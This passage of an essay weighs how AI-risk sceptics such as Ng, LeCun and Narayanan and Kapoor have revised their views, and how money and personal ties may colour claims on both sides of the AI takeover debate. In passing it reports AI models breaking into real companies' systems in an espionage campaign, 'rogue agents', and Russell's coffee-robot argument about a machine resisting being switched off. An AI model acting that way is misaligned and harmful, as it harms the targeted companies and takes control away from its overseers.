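**Ng** has changed his emphasis. None of the harms he listed in his first reply to the extinction warning required a malicious person, but by 2024 he was supporting laws against sexual deepfakes and fake reviews. In his signed letter in the 2026 Halloween issue of The Batch, he acknowledges that AI's power leaves its developers with "real problems to solve", then repeats that people use fear to attract publicity and influence investors and politicians. The article about rogue agents in the same issue describes their behaviour in more worrying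 terms, but Ng didn't sign it, so it is poor evidence that his view has changed.

**Narayanan and Kapoor** have changed their emphasis and some of their views. In September 2025, they announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they would write less about AI's present effects and more about its medium-term future, because their essay had been unexpectedly influential. A year later, they changed their minds on three points and admitted they had been mistaken, but they did not say that takeover had become more likely. They have been less certain than LeCun from the start and have said more about what would prove them wrong, which makes it easier for them to revise one belief without giving up the rest.

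Etzioni changed his mind about the danger malicious people posed to the 2024 election, which he had overestimated. His view of AI takeover has changed little since 2014.

In 2023, Mitchell consistently treated misuse as a more plausible danger than rogue AI, but doubted that either would destroy humanity. Li has concentrated on present harms. Neither has a long enough record on both misuse and rogue AI to show whether their views have changed.

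### Financial interests and personal ties

Each side accuses the other of being influenced by money. Several of the sceptics would benefit if the public believed them. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*), so it gains if customers think language models are a dead end and governments leave AI alone. Ng invests in AI start-ups, and Etzioni has made money from one. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book, due in 2027, based on their theory that AI is a normal technology, and it would be harder to sell if that theory began to look wrong.

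Critics also accuse the laboratories of self-interest. LeCun told Axios that their chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Anthropic has a reason to impress investors, since its shares were due to go on public sale on 19 November, according to Zvi (2026) in *AI #195*.

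The columnist Parmy Olson argues in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (2026) that Anthropic clings to its safety mission while building ever more powerful agents. Its leaders may not believe their own warnings, or they may sincerely believe that someone less careful would build the agents if they didn't. Either way, their behaviour is better evidence of their motives than of how dangerous the agents are.

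LeCun's explanations don't fit together easily. He says chief executives exaggerate AI's power in order to sell it, but he told Forlini that telling people AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If the warnings drive customers away, a wish to sell more doesn't explain them. He also calls Dario Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes what he says. A company could exaggerate its product's abilities for profit and warn of extinction out of conviction, but then the profit motive explains only the exaggeration.

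Some evidence suggests that many of the warnings are sincere. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. People who are only trying to raise a share price have no reason to do that, although the staff's distress doesn't show that their fear is justified.

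LeCun also points to family ties. Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. The connection may help explain which ideas he encountered, but it doesn't affect whether they are correct.

The timing of a person's statements can be better evidence of whether money shaped their views. Etzioni rejected the idea of an AI takeover in 2014, long before he co-founded the agent company Vercept, so that view can't have come from his stake in the company. LeCun kept his view when he left Meta, although his new company gives him another reason to hold it. The idea of a takeover is also much older than today's AI companies, which counts against Ball's charge. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that people should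 expect machines to take control at some stage.

Statements against a speaker's interests also deserve extra weight. LeCun admitted that language models were not controllable while his employer was publishing them. Kapoor and Narayanan listed their mistakes while writing a book about the same theory. Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into real companies' systems.

Interests matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for something. Anthropic did not name the victims of the espionage campaign, so its reason to exaggerate was relevant until others could check the evidence. LeCun's confidence in a design that nobody has built at full scale deserves similar caution. But Russell's argument about the coffee robot rests on a calculation that anyone can check, so a financial interest in its conclusion would not weaken it.

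LeCun's advice to ignore chief executives would be a poor rule even for judging his own statements. He told Axios that economists, not the heads of AI companies, should forecast AI's effects on jobs, then called the prediction that AI will eliminate 20 per cent of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He is not an economist, and he has a stake in AI. But readers can check his argument that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains.

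If a company would call its model dangerous whether or not it was, its warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety. In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that Amodei and the heads of other laboratories may have selfish reasons for wanting to slow AI down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.
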